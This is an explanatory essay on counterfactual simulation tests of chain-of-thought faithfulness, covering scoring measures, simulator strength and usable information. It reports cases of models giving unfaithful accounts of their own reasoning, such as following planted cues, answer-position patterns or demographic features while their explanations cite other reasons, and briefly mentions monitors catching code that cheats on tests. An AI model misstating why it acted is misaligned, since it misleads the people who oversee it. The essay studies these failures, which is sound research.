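# How the simulating model limits what counterfactual tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness can show

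## What is counterfactual simulation, and why does it need a simulator?

Counterfactual simulation is a method for testing explanations of a language model's behaviour. The target model answers a question and explains its answer. The simulator, which is a second model or a person, reads the explanation and predicts what the target model will answer when the question changes. If the predictions are correct more often with the explanation than without it, the explanation contains some information about how the target model behaves. Researchers now often apply the test to the reasoning that language models write before they answer.

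That step-by-step reasoning is called chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a typical model writes that it needs the third side, applies the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, and adds the three lengths to get 30 cm. Writing out the steps often improves the answer, and the steps also look like a record of how the model reached it.

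Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the model's answer. It is separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against taking one as evidence of the other. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it.

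Plenty of evidence shows that plausible text can mislead. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice options so that the right choice was always at the same letter. Two early chat models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often followed the pattern to wrong answers and justified those answers in their chains of thought without mentioning the pattern. Lindsey and colleagues examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table of rough sums with a separate calculation. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits from column to column, as taught in school.

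Even when a chain of thought affects the answer, its wording is a poor guide to which steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each step, let the model finish many times, and counted how often it still reached its original answer. One geometry solution had two steps that read almost alike, in which the model says it may have made an error and goes back to check. One step left the chance of reaching the final answer unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. When judge models tried to identify the important steps from the text alone, the best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the data. The judges were fairly small models and larger ones did better, so a stronger judge might close some of that gap.

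If reading an explanation is not enough to judge it, a researcher has to get predictions from it and check them against the model. Some explanations produce predictions directly. For example, a decision tree that summarizes a model is a small program, so a researcher can run it and count how often it agrees with the model. An explanation in English can't be run, so a simulator has to read it and turn it into a prediction.

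### The procedure

The standard illustration comes from Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, and has four steps.

1. The target model receives the question "Can eagles fly?", answers yes, and gives the explanation "all birds can fly".
2. A person or a model writes a counterfactual, which is a changed version of the question: "Can penguins fly?"
3. The simulator reads the original question, the answer and the explanation, and predicts the target model's answer to the counterfactual. If all birds can fly, the prediction has to be yes.
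4. The target model answers the counterfactual, and the researcher compares its answer with the prediction.

The score depends on whether the simulator's prediction matches the target model's answer, not on whether that answer is true of penguins. If the target model answers no, it is right about penguins, but the prediction counts as a miss because the explanation misled the simulator. If it answers yes, its explanation was accurate even though its answer is wrong.

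Chen and colleagues also found a real failure of this kind. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It said yes, because a BLT contains bacon and Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer for pork belly, but when asked whether that is hard to get in Casablanca, GPT-4 said no. Nothing in the original explanation was false or illogical, so checking its facts and logic would not have revealed the problem.

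Chen and colleagues told their simulators to predict an answer to a counterfactual only where the explanation, together with common sense, entails one. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" entails a yes to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", because pigs are omnivores. "Omnivores can eat meat" doesn't entail an answer to that question, so the researchers would set it aside as unsimulatable. In this version of the test, the simulator's judgments therefore also determine which questions count. On StrategyQA, a collection of yes/no questions that take several facts to answer, only about 59% of the generated counterfactuals were kept.

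### Precision, gain and normalized gain

Chen and colleagues score an explanation by its simulation precision, the share of predictions drawn from it that match the target model's actual answers:

simulation precision = correct predictions / predictions made

Suppose a researcher generates ten counterfactual questions. The simulator can infer an answer from the explanation for six of them, and five of those six predictions match the model's actual answers. Precision is 5/6, or 83%, because it excludes the four questions that the explanation doesn't settle.

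GPT-4's actual figures on StrategyQA were close to that, at 81.1% for chains of thought and 83.9% for explanations it wrote after answering. Random guessing would give 50% on yes/no questions. To test whether the measure responds to the quality of explanations, the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, and precision dropped from 83.4% to 38.2%. They also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012), which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning.

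Precision has an obvious gap, though. A simulator may predict correctly because the explanation helped, or because the answer was easy to guess anyway, and the number is the same in both cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have each simulator predict twice. It sees the original question, the target model's answer and the counterfactual both times, but the explanation only once. Accuracy without the explanation is the baseline accuracy, and the difference is the simulatability gain:

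simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − baseline accuracy

If a simulator gets 80 of 100 counterfactuals right without explanations and 86 right with them, the gain is 6 percentage points. But a simulator that starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points, and one that starts at 60% can gain 40. To put the two on a common scale, Mayne and colleagues divide by the room for improvement and call the result the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

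NSG = (accuracy with explanation − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

In the example, NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The same 6-point gain from a baseline of 60% would give 0.06/0.40, or 15%. An NSG of 1 means every prediction was correct with the explanations, and 0 means the explanations made no difference to accuracy. A fall from 80% to 76% gives −20%, because the explanations reduced accuracy overall.

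NSG reflects only the net change in correct predictions. The six extra correct answers in the example might be six corrected errors, or ten corrected errors and four correct predictions that the explanation made wrong. NSG is also unstable when the baseline is high. With 100 counterfactuals and a baseline of 95%, there are only five errors to correct, so a single changed prediction moves NSG by 20 points.

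Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and averaged the results over five simulators. Gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points and NSG from 11.0% to 36.5%, so for the best models, explanations removed about a third of the baseline errors on balance. But for the models they list, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

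NSG is not always positive. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a test with different material and five other simulators in which the explanations of two untrained target models gave no uplift.

### Planted cues and related questions

The eagle and the penguin are an example of one kind of counterfactual, the related question. The other kind removes a planted cue, and the two require rather different things of a simulator. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses both.

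Researchers use a related question to test whether the stated reasoning carries over to a new case. Hase and Potts have a language model write the new cases, for instance by asking about different entities or by changing "most" to "least". Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, make smaller edits, such as changing "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" to ask about a sports car. Mayne and colleagues use real records from public datasets instead of invented questions. In their heart-disease task, the counterfactual is another patient whose description differs from the original in at most two features. If the second patient differs only in age and the target model changes its diagnosis, a faithful explanation of the original diagnosis should have mentioned age.

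In a cue test, the original question contains a planted cue, and the counterfactual is the same question without it. A typical cue is the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". Other cues give the user's opinion or a fake leaked answer key. In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a woman posts that she ate the last donut, which her husband had been saving for the morning. The question is whether this was morally unacceptable, and the prompt includes the user's opinion that the answer is no. The target model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, answered no, reasoning that eating a spouse's donut is a minor matter. Without the user's opinion, it answered yes. The chain of thought did not give that opinion as a reason for the answer, so a simulator relying on it has good reason to predict no again.

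In a cue test, the researcher knows exactly what changed, and the simulator only has to judge whether the explanation shows that the cue decided the answer. As Hase and Potts acknowledge, these tests are artificial. Real prompts seldom include a cue such as a Stanford professor's opinion. Related questions vary much more widely, but when a prediction fails, it is harder to tell which part of the explanation was at fault.

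Detection problems need their own scores because most cues usually don't change the model's answer. The six cues that Hase and Potts used for training changed gpt-oss-120b's answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, in 35% of cases, and the six they held back for testing did so in only 16%. At the lower rate, 160 out of 1,000 answers would change when the cue is removed. A simulator that ignored the chain of thought and always predicted "no change" would be right 84% of the time but would miss all 160 cases the test is meant to find.

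Two rates bring this out. Recall is the share of real flips that the simulator predicts. The false positive rate is the share of unflipped answers for which it wrongly predicts a flip, which can happen when a chain of thought credits the cue for an answer the model would have given anyway. Hase and Potts combine the two in the G-mean:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate))

Three invented simulators on those 1,000 questions show how far the measures diverge.

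| Simulator | Flips caught (of 160) | False alarms (of 840) | Accuracy | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts no change | 0 | 0 | 84.0% | 0% |
| Catches few flips | 20 | 21 | 83.9% | 35% |
| Catches most flips | 120 | 84 | 87.6% | 82% |

The three simulators have nearly the same accuracy, and the one that catches 20 flips scores slightly lower than the one that catches none. The middle row is plausible. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Hase and Potts measured a recall of 12% before they trained the target model to explain itself better. The G-mean multiplies the two rates, so a simulator cannot score well by always predicting "no change" or always predicting a flip.

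### From students to language models

Counterfactual simulation is older than chains of thought, and the first simulators were people. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two ways to judge whether a machine-learning system is interpretable. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and works out what would have to change for the system to give a different output.

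Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned the counterfactual exercise into a prediction task, because asking people to invent edits does not scale. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 responses across both exercises. In the counterfactual test, each student predicted a classifier's output on edited inputs, then predicted again with explanations of its outputs on the original inputs. The researchers balanced the data so that guessing the true label would not help. Algorithms generated the explanations, which took forms such as a list of influential words with weights rather than prose. Only one of the five explanation methods clearly improved accuracy on the counterfactual test, by 9.5 points, and students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it would help them.

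Later that year Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, replaced most of the human work with T5, a language model they trained to predict the target model's outputs. They scored explanations written in ordinary language by how much better the simulator predicted with them than with the input alone, a subtraction that Mayne and colleagues later adopted. The simulator predicted the answer to the same question that the explanation was about, so the explanation could reveal the answer. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues had simulators predict answers to other questions.

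Chen and colleagues used both people and a model as simulators. For StrategyQA, they assigned each counterfactual to three crowdworkers who had passed an eleven-question exam. For their other dataset, they used GPT-4, after checking that it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. *ALMANACS*, a benchmark also from 2023, used GPT-4 as the predictor too, but recommended it as a supplement to human predictors, not a replacement.

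Most studies have since replaced human simulators with models. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, attribute the change to the expense of human studies and the difficulty of scaling them. Mayne and colleagues' study involved 1.26 million predictions (18 target models × 7,000 question pairs × five simulators × two conditions), while Hase and Bansal gathered 2,166 from students. Some researchers, including Hong and Roth, still use both human and model simulators.

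### Faithfulness with a restricted reader

Chen and colleagues describe simulatability as a special case of faithfulness. Researchers have often tested faithfulness by checking whether any predictor, including a specially trained black-box model, can recover the target model's outputs from the explanation. For simulatability, the predictor must be a person. If the explanation were the target model's raw weights, for example, it would be perfectly faithful, because anyone who ran them would get every answer right. But it would not be simulatable, because a person could predict nothing by reading billions of numbers.

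Hong and Roth restate the definition so that the restricted reader may be a person or a language-model judge. This matters because people and models differ in what they can get out of a text, as do weak and strong models. Whether an explanation is simulatable therefore depends on the reader, and a score is incomplete unless the reader is reported with it.

The special-case claim also rests on defining faithfulness by prediction. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the explanation must identify the factors that caused the answer and correctly describe how they combined. By that standard, an explanation can be simulatable and still unfaithful. Suppose the target model says it added 36 and 59 by carrying digits, and a simulator that accepts this explanation has to predict its answer to 36 plus 58. Carrying digits gives 94, and so does the target model's mixture of lookup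 and calculation, as long as it adds correctly. The simulator's prediction will be right for every sum the target model gets right, even though the explanation leaves out the lookup that helped produce the answer.

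## How do a simulator's errors and knowledge enter the score?

A wrong prediction in a counterfactual test can have five causes, and all of them count the same in the score. The explanation may leave out something that mattered or give a false reason. The simulator may misread the explanation or lack background knowledge, or the target model may answer at random.

### Five causes of a wrong prediction

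Mayne and colleagues give a clear example of omission, using a task in which models guess from 1994 US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered yes for a never-married white woman who worked as an executive manager, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It answered no for a divorced Black woman with the same job, age range and education. Its explanation for the first answer mentioned neither race nor marital status, so no simulator could have learned from it that the answer would change.

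Other explanations give a reason that isn't the real one. In *Would this change your answer?*, researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and its chain of thought gave the show's fame as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts. A simulator that relied on the chain of thought would have predicted that the show's position made no difference.

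Some errors arise because the simulator misreads the explanation. Chen and colleagues describe an explanation that a monkey would not outlive a human, because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. The counterfactual was "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some annotators thought the explanation was enough to infer the model's answer, since it shows that the model compares lifespans. Others disagreed, because it doesn't give the lifespan of a turtle or a shark. At least one group must have misjudged what the explanation supports.

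A simulator can also read an explanation correctly and still predict the wrong answer because it doesn't know what the target model believes. Suppose the target model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks but believes that pigs are not omnivores. It will answer no to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", which is consistent with its explanation, but a simulator that knows what pigs eat will predict yes. Chen and colleagues accept some of these errors. They tell annotators to fill gaps with ordinary human knowledge, because finding out what the target model believes about every counterfactual would take too long. Mayne and colleagues instead keep their counterfactuals close to the original question, so that predictions depend on fewer new facts.

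Missing background knowledge is easy to confuse with omission, but a missing fact is an omission only if it influenced the original answer. Suppose a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a simulator also needs to know what a dollar bill weighs. The explanation isn't unfaithful for leaving that out, because the model had no reason to mention it when comparing a hummingbird with a pea.

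Finally, the target model may have no stable answer to predict. In one of Mayne and colleagues' crash dilemmas, both options killed five people, and GPT-5.2 wrote that it chose "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". If that was true, the explanation was completely faithful, but a simulator could still only guess at the next case. The researchers took one answer per question, so they couldn't tell whether the choice was arbitrary. Repeated sampling would show whether it was and how high any simulator could score.

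### How misreading changes precision

For yes/no questions, a short formula shows how much misreading matters. Let p be the precision that a perfect reader would measure, meaning the share of counterfactuals on which the explanation, correctly read, gives the target model's actual answer. Let e be the misreading rate. With only two answers, a misreading always turns a yes into a no or a no into a yes. The simulator therefore predicts correctly in two situations: when it correctly reads an accurate explanation, and when it misreads a misleading one and hits the right answer by accident. If it misreads all explanations equally often, then

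measured precision = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

and, solving for p,

p = (measured precision − e) / (1 − 2e)

Chen and colleagues measured a precision of about 80% on StrategyQA and described it as low. If the simulator misreads 10% of the time, a measured precision of 80% means that p, the share of counterfactuals on which the explanations are accurate, is 0.70/0.80, or 87.5%. For example, out of 800 counterfactuals, the explanations are accurate on 700 and misleading on 100. The simulator misreads 70 of the accurate cases and 10 of the misleading ones, so it predicts 630 + 10 = 640 correctly, which is 80%. If it misreads 20% of the time, p is 0.60/0.60, or 100%, which means the explanations were always accurate and every wrong prediction came from the simulator misreading an explanation.

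Misreading pulls every score towards 50%, so it also makes bad explanations look better. Chen and colleagues measured 83.4% for normal explanations and 38.2% for arguments for the rejected answer. If their annotators misread one case in ten, the true figures would be 91.8% and 35.3%, and the gap would be 56.5 points instead of 45.2.

When researchers compare target models, misreading does little harm if its rate is the same for every model, because it shrinks the differences between scores without changing their order. The order can change if some models' explanations are harder to read than others'. Suppose p is 90% for model A's explanations and 80% for model B's, but simulators misread A's 20% of the time and B's only 5%. Model A then scores 74% and model B scores 77%, although A's explanations are more accurate.

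For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that raw chains of thought produced a lower NSG than the explanations the models wrote for users. The chains of thought averaged 722 words and the explanations 135. They suggest that the extra length may make the relevant parts harder to extract. If length lowers the score, part of the difference reflects how hard the text is to read rather than how faithful it is. The researchers also point out that only the explanations answered a direct request to state the important factors.

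### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the simulator is equally likely to err in either direction, but Mayne and colleagues found a consistent bias toward predicting a change. When the target model's answer stayed the same, their simulators predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it. With a bias like this, the score depends on what share of the counterfactuals change the target model's answer. For example, a simulator given perfect explanations might misread a fifth of those implying "no change" and none of the others. It would score 82% if 90 of 100 answers stayed the same, and 90% if only 50 did.

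The formula's independence assumption is a more serious problem. The formula assumes that the simulator misreads accurate and misleading explanations equally often, but the simulator's own knowledge can make it misread an explanation precisely when doing so produces a correct prediction. If the explanation is "all birds can fly", the simulator should predict that the target model will say penguins can fly. A simulator that knows they can't may disregard the explanation and predict no. If the target model also knows this and answers no, the misreading counts as a success. Hase and Potts try to prevent this by warning the simulator that the target model is not perfectly accurate and that always predicting the correct answer will not work, even when the question looks simple.

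If misreadings are not independent of whether the explanation is accurate, the correction can go either way. Suppose again that measured precision is 80% and the misreading rate is 10%. If all the misreadings fell on accurate explanations, they lowered measured precision by 10 points, and p is 90%. If they all fell on misleading ones, they raised it by 10 points, and p is 70%. From these two figures alone, we can conclude only that p is between 70% and 90%.

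When the simulator and the target are both language models, their errors are likely to be somewhat correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On one large set of benchmark results, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. Errors were also more correlated among more accurate models. The models were answering ordinary test questions, not predicting another model's answers, so the size of the effect in a simulation test is unknown. But a simulator that shares the target's mistakes can predict them regardless of what the explanation says.

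In Chen and colleagues' version of the test, the simulator can also be wrong about which counterfactual questions the explanations settle. Suppose the explanations settle 60 questions and the simulator gets 50 of them right, so precision is 83%. If the simulator wrongly treats another 20 as settled and guesses, it will get about 10 of those right. Precision then falls to about 60/80, or 75%, even though the explanations are the same.

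### Why a better simulator can gain less, or more

Simulatability gain removes some of the simulator's prior knowledge from the score, but the score still depends on the simulator. A hypothetical test with 100 yes/no items shows why.

Of the 100 items, any simulator can predict 50 from the question and the target model's original answer. Only a strong simulator can predict another 25 from the same material, and no simulator can predict the last 25 without an explanation. Simulators guess on the items they can't predict and get half of them right. Without explanations, the weak simulator therefore scores 75% (50 known items plus 25 correct guesses out of 50), and the strong one scores 87.5% (75 known items plus 12.5 correct guesses out of 25).

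Now suppose the explanations plainly state what is needed to predict the 25 items that only the strong simulator could predict before. They also contain clues to 10 of the last 25, but only the strong simulator can use them. The weak simulator gains more than the strong one, which could already predict the first of these groups and gains only from the clues. If the explanations contained only the clues, the strong simulator would gain more.

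| Explanations | Simulator | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements and clues | Weak | 75% | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 50% |
| Plain statements and clues | Strong | 87.5% | 92.5% | 5 points | 40% |
| Clues only | Weak | 75% | 75% | 0 points | 0% |
| Clues only | Strong | 87.5% | 92.5% | 5 points | 40% |

NSG corrects for the strong simulator having less room to improve, but not for how much of the explanation is new to it or how much it can understand. In the invented example, the weak simulator scores 50% with one set of explanations and 0% with the other, while the strong simulator scores 40% with both. A researcher who used only the strong simulator would conclude that the two sets were equally informative, although one contains everything in the other and much more. Real simulators do differ in how much they gain, but the example shows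 only that either simulator can gain more than the other.

### Usable information

Information theory has a general way to describe this dependence on the reader. Its standard measure, mutual information, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, for a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the trouble with that assumption using intercepted messages in code. By the standard measure, the messages are highly informative about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decode them. Someone who can't break the code learns almost nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a class of readers, V:

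usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here Y is the outcome to predict and X is the text. H_V(Y) is the uncertainty of the best reader in the class without the text, and H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty of the best reader with it. A reader's uncertainty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, averaged over cases. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A reader who is certain and right has 0 bits of uncertainty, and one who gives even odds on a yes/no question has 1 bit.

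A simulator always sees something besides the explanation, and the definition has to allow for this. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives a version in which the reader has the baseline material in both conditions. Call that material B, which here means the original question, the target model's answer and the counterfactual, and call the explanation E:

usable information in E beyond B = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, E)

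Usable information is simulatability gain measured with uncertainty instead of accuracy. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the class of readers never raises uncertainty, with or without the explanation, because the larger class still contains every reader in the smaller one. Usable information is the difference between these two uncertainties, so it can rise or fall as the class grows.

We can measure this in bits for the 100 items if each simulator gives even odds wherever it would guess. With the fuller explanations, the weak simulator's uncertainty falls from 0.50 to 0.25 bits per item, a gain of 0.25 bits of usable information. The strong simulator's uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.15 bits, a gain of 0.10. With the clues alone, the weak simulator gains nothing and the strong one gains 0.10 bits.

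Simulatability gain drops for the strong simulator because it understands the question in the baseline better than a weaker simulator does. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) consider a baseline with no input. A model can then learn only how common each answer is, which almost any model can do. Both classes of model therefore start with the same uncertainty, and the larger class always extracts at least as much information from the input. Simulatability gain loses this guarantee because the simulator has to interpret the baseline.

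In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) applied the conditional version to written explanations. Their baseline was an empty restatement of the question and answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator", so an explanation scored well only if it added something to this baseline. They trained one copy of a language model with the explanations and another without them. This comes close to finding the best reader in a class, as the theory requires. Counterfactual tests usually prompt an existing model instead, so they measure what that simulator did rather than what the best possible reader of its kind could do.

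Xu and colleagues require that a reader can always ignore the text, so the best reader never does worse with it and usable information cannot be negative. A prompted simulator may believe a misleading explanation and do worse than it would have without one, so its measured gain can be negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that even the best reader can score below zero on single items, although its average score cannot be negative.

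Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in confidence. If an explanation raises the probability that a simulator gives to the right answer from 55% to 95%, it supplies about 0.8 bits of information on that item. But the simulator's prediction was already correct without the explanation, so the simulatability gain on that item is zero.

### Information that is present but not extracted

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when reasoning contains information that a reader fails to use. They study monitors, models that read a prompt and a chain of thought and predict some property of the output, such as whether code cheats on its tests. A monitor judges the output that the reasoning accompanied, while a simulator predicts the output for a counterfactual input, so their results apply to simulation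 tests only by analogy.

An ideal monitor that reads the chain of thought is at least as accurate as one that reads only the prompt. The difference in accuracy is at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the property, given the prompt. If I = 0, the chain of thought can't help. If I = 0.005 in natural-log units, it can add at most 10 percentage points. No monitor is guaranteed to reach this maximum. Reasoning can also be informative about the output in general but not about the property in question.

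Real monitors fall short of the ideal, and Anwar and colleagues divide the shortfall into two parts. The information gap is the difference between the output the monitor predicts from a given chain of thought and the output the model produces. Elicitation error is the monitor's failure to recognize the property even when it has the output. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger part for current models, because in many recorded failures the monitor misjudged what it was shown, for example because of a misleading rationalization.

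That expectation probably doesn't carry over to counterfactual simulation. A yes is easy to recognize, so a simulator that knows the output has almost nothing left to misjudge. Almost all of its shortfall would come from the information gap, which covers both misreading and missing background knowledge. Anwar and colleagues suggest closing that gap by choosing a monitor that models the target better, or by training the monitor on examples of the target's reasoning and outputs. The target model would have no gap as a simulator, but it could simply answer the counterfactual, so the explanation could add little to its baseline.

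### What a null result and a positive gain show

Explanations that produce no gain are not necessarily unfaithful. In the 100 items, the clues were accurate and informative, but the weak simulator gained nothing from them. The strong simulator would have gained nothing from explanations that contained only the plain statements, because it already knew the answers. The gain can also be zero because explanations correct some predictions and spoil as many others.

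Even a mix of weak and strong simulators can fail to detect better explanations, because the weak ones may understand too little and the strong ones may have too little left to learn. *Would this change your answer?* gives this as a possible reason why training models to explain their behaviour did not consistently improve simulatability. However, in cases with a single verified trigger, such as a particular phrase in the prompt, the models named the trigger more often after training. The researchers treat this as preliminary, because the same automated pipeline produced both the training data and the check. The simulators may therefore have missed some real improvement, although the researchers also found that the trained explanations were often confidently wrong.

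A null result is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness if the simulator had many errors left to correct and had already predicted better when given explanations known to be accurate. If either condition is missing, the result may show only that the simulator was a poor choice for the test.

A positive gain is easier to interpret. If it is too large to be chance, the explanations contained information that helped this simulator predict the target model, though that information need not be new. In the fuller set of explanations, the weak simulator's whole gain came from items that a better reader could have predicted from the question. For the same reason, Anwar and colleagues' maximum limits the gain of an ideal reader but not that of a weak simulator, which may be learning about the task rather than the target model.

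Some of the gain in accuracy from explanations may come from correcting the simulator's bias toward predicting change. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations cut false predictions of change by about a third to a half, depending on the simulator. They take this as a reason to trust the accuracy measured with explanations. But it also means that a less biased simulator would have gained less from the same explanations.

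A gain also does not show that the stated reason caused the answer. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The other model had no access to the target's internal processing, but its explanations worked nearly as well. NSG fell from 34.2% to 31.2% for the Qwen 3 models and from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. Across five model families, substitutes achieved roughly 88% to 95% of the original NSG. Most of the benefit therefore came from reasons that another model could supply for the same answer. The remaining 1.7 to 4.3 points are better evidence of self-knowledge, which is how Mayne and colleagues interpret them.

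In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had been there less than two years, while Sonnet stressed her low pay and junior position given her age and degree. The counterfactual changed her time in the job to three to five years and her education to a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 then predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five simulators predicted both answers correctly when given each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped. But because the counterfactual changed both her education and her time in the job, the correct predictions don't establish that time in the job changed GPT-5.2's answer.

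## What happens to the score when a stronger simulator is used?

A stronger simulator usually predicts the target model more accurately, but it may gain less from an explanation than a weaker one, or even lose accuracy. In a 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations almost always helped five simulators, though a strong one gained less than a weak one. In *Would this change your answer?*, also from 2026, explanations from specially trained models made weak simulators more accurate and strong ones less accurate.

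### Seven datasets and five simulators

Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 question pairs from each of seven datasets. Six are tables in which each record lists 8 to 13 features of a person. The target model uses these features to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, whether an employee will leave, whether someone earns over $50,000, or whether a bank customer will open a deposit account. The seventh contains self-driving-car dilemmas.

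The researchers used real records because edited records can describe impossible cases. When they tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. Nobody could tell from an explanation how a model should respond to her.

The five simulators were gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, Qwen3-32B from Alibaba, and Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. The researchers acknowledge that none was state of the art. The table shows averages across all five simulators for ten of the 18 target models. The last column is the share of explanations with which all five simulators predicted wrongly. In model names, a number followed by B is the size in billions of parameters.

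| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
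| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models produce poor self-explanations, but beyond a modest size there is no clear trend. Among the six Qwen 3 models, NSG rises with each increase in size. In the Gemma 3 family, it rises from 17.5% at 1B to 36.5% at 4B, the highest score of all 18 models, and then levels off.

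The score depends at least as much on the task as on the target model. Average NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes records and 6.0% on the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so its explanations made the simulators' predictions worse.

### A weak and a strong simulator compared

The averages hide large differences between simulators. Qwen3-32B was a relatively weak predictor in this study and Gemini 3 Flash a strong one.

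| Simulator | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 points | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 points | 23% |

Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate without explanations than Qwen3-32B was with them. Explanations improved Gemini's accuracy by less than half as much. Having less room to improve doesn't fully explain this difference, because Gemini's NSG, which corrects for that, was still 11 points lower.

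The two rows probably don't cover the same questions, though. Another breakdown in the study pools the simulators. There, most target models have about 21,000 predictions, which is what three simulators would produce on 7,000 pairs, but GPT-5.2 has about 34,000, close to what five would produce. The sample sizes suggest that the figures for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini cover only the three GPT-5 target models, while those for the open simulators cover all 18.

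This mismatch is unlikely to explain the result. Averaged over all five simulators, the GPT-5 models have an NSG of about 34%, against 29% for all 18 models. If Gemini 3 Flash's row covers only GPT-5 models, the explanations it received were better than average, and it still gained less from them. Without explanations, the GPT-5 models are also less than a point easier to predict than average, which accounts for little of the 14-point difference in baseline accuracy.

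The two simulators differ in developer and training as well as in strength. Mayne and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two target models and found a small improvement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none for GPT-5.2. But this changed the explanations while the simulator stayed the same. To isolate the effect of the simulator's thinking time, a researcher would have to run one simulator on the same explanations at several levels of reasoning effort.

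### False predictions of change

Much of the weak simulators' extra gain may come from correcting their bias toward predicting a change. Small open models were especially prone to this bias in Mayne and colleagues' study.

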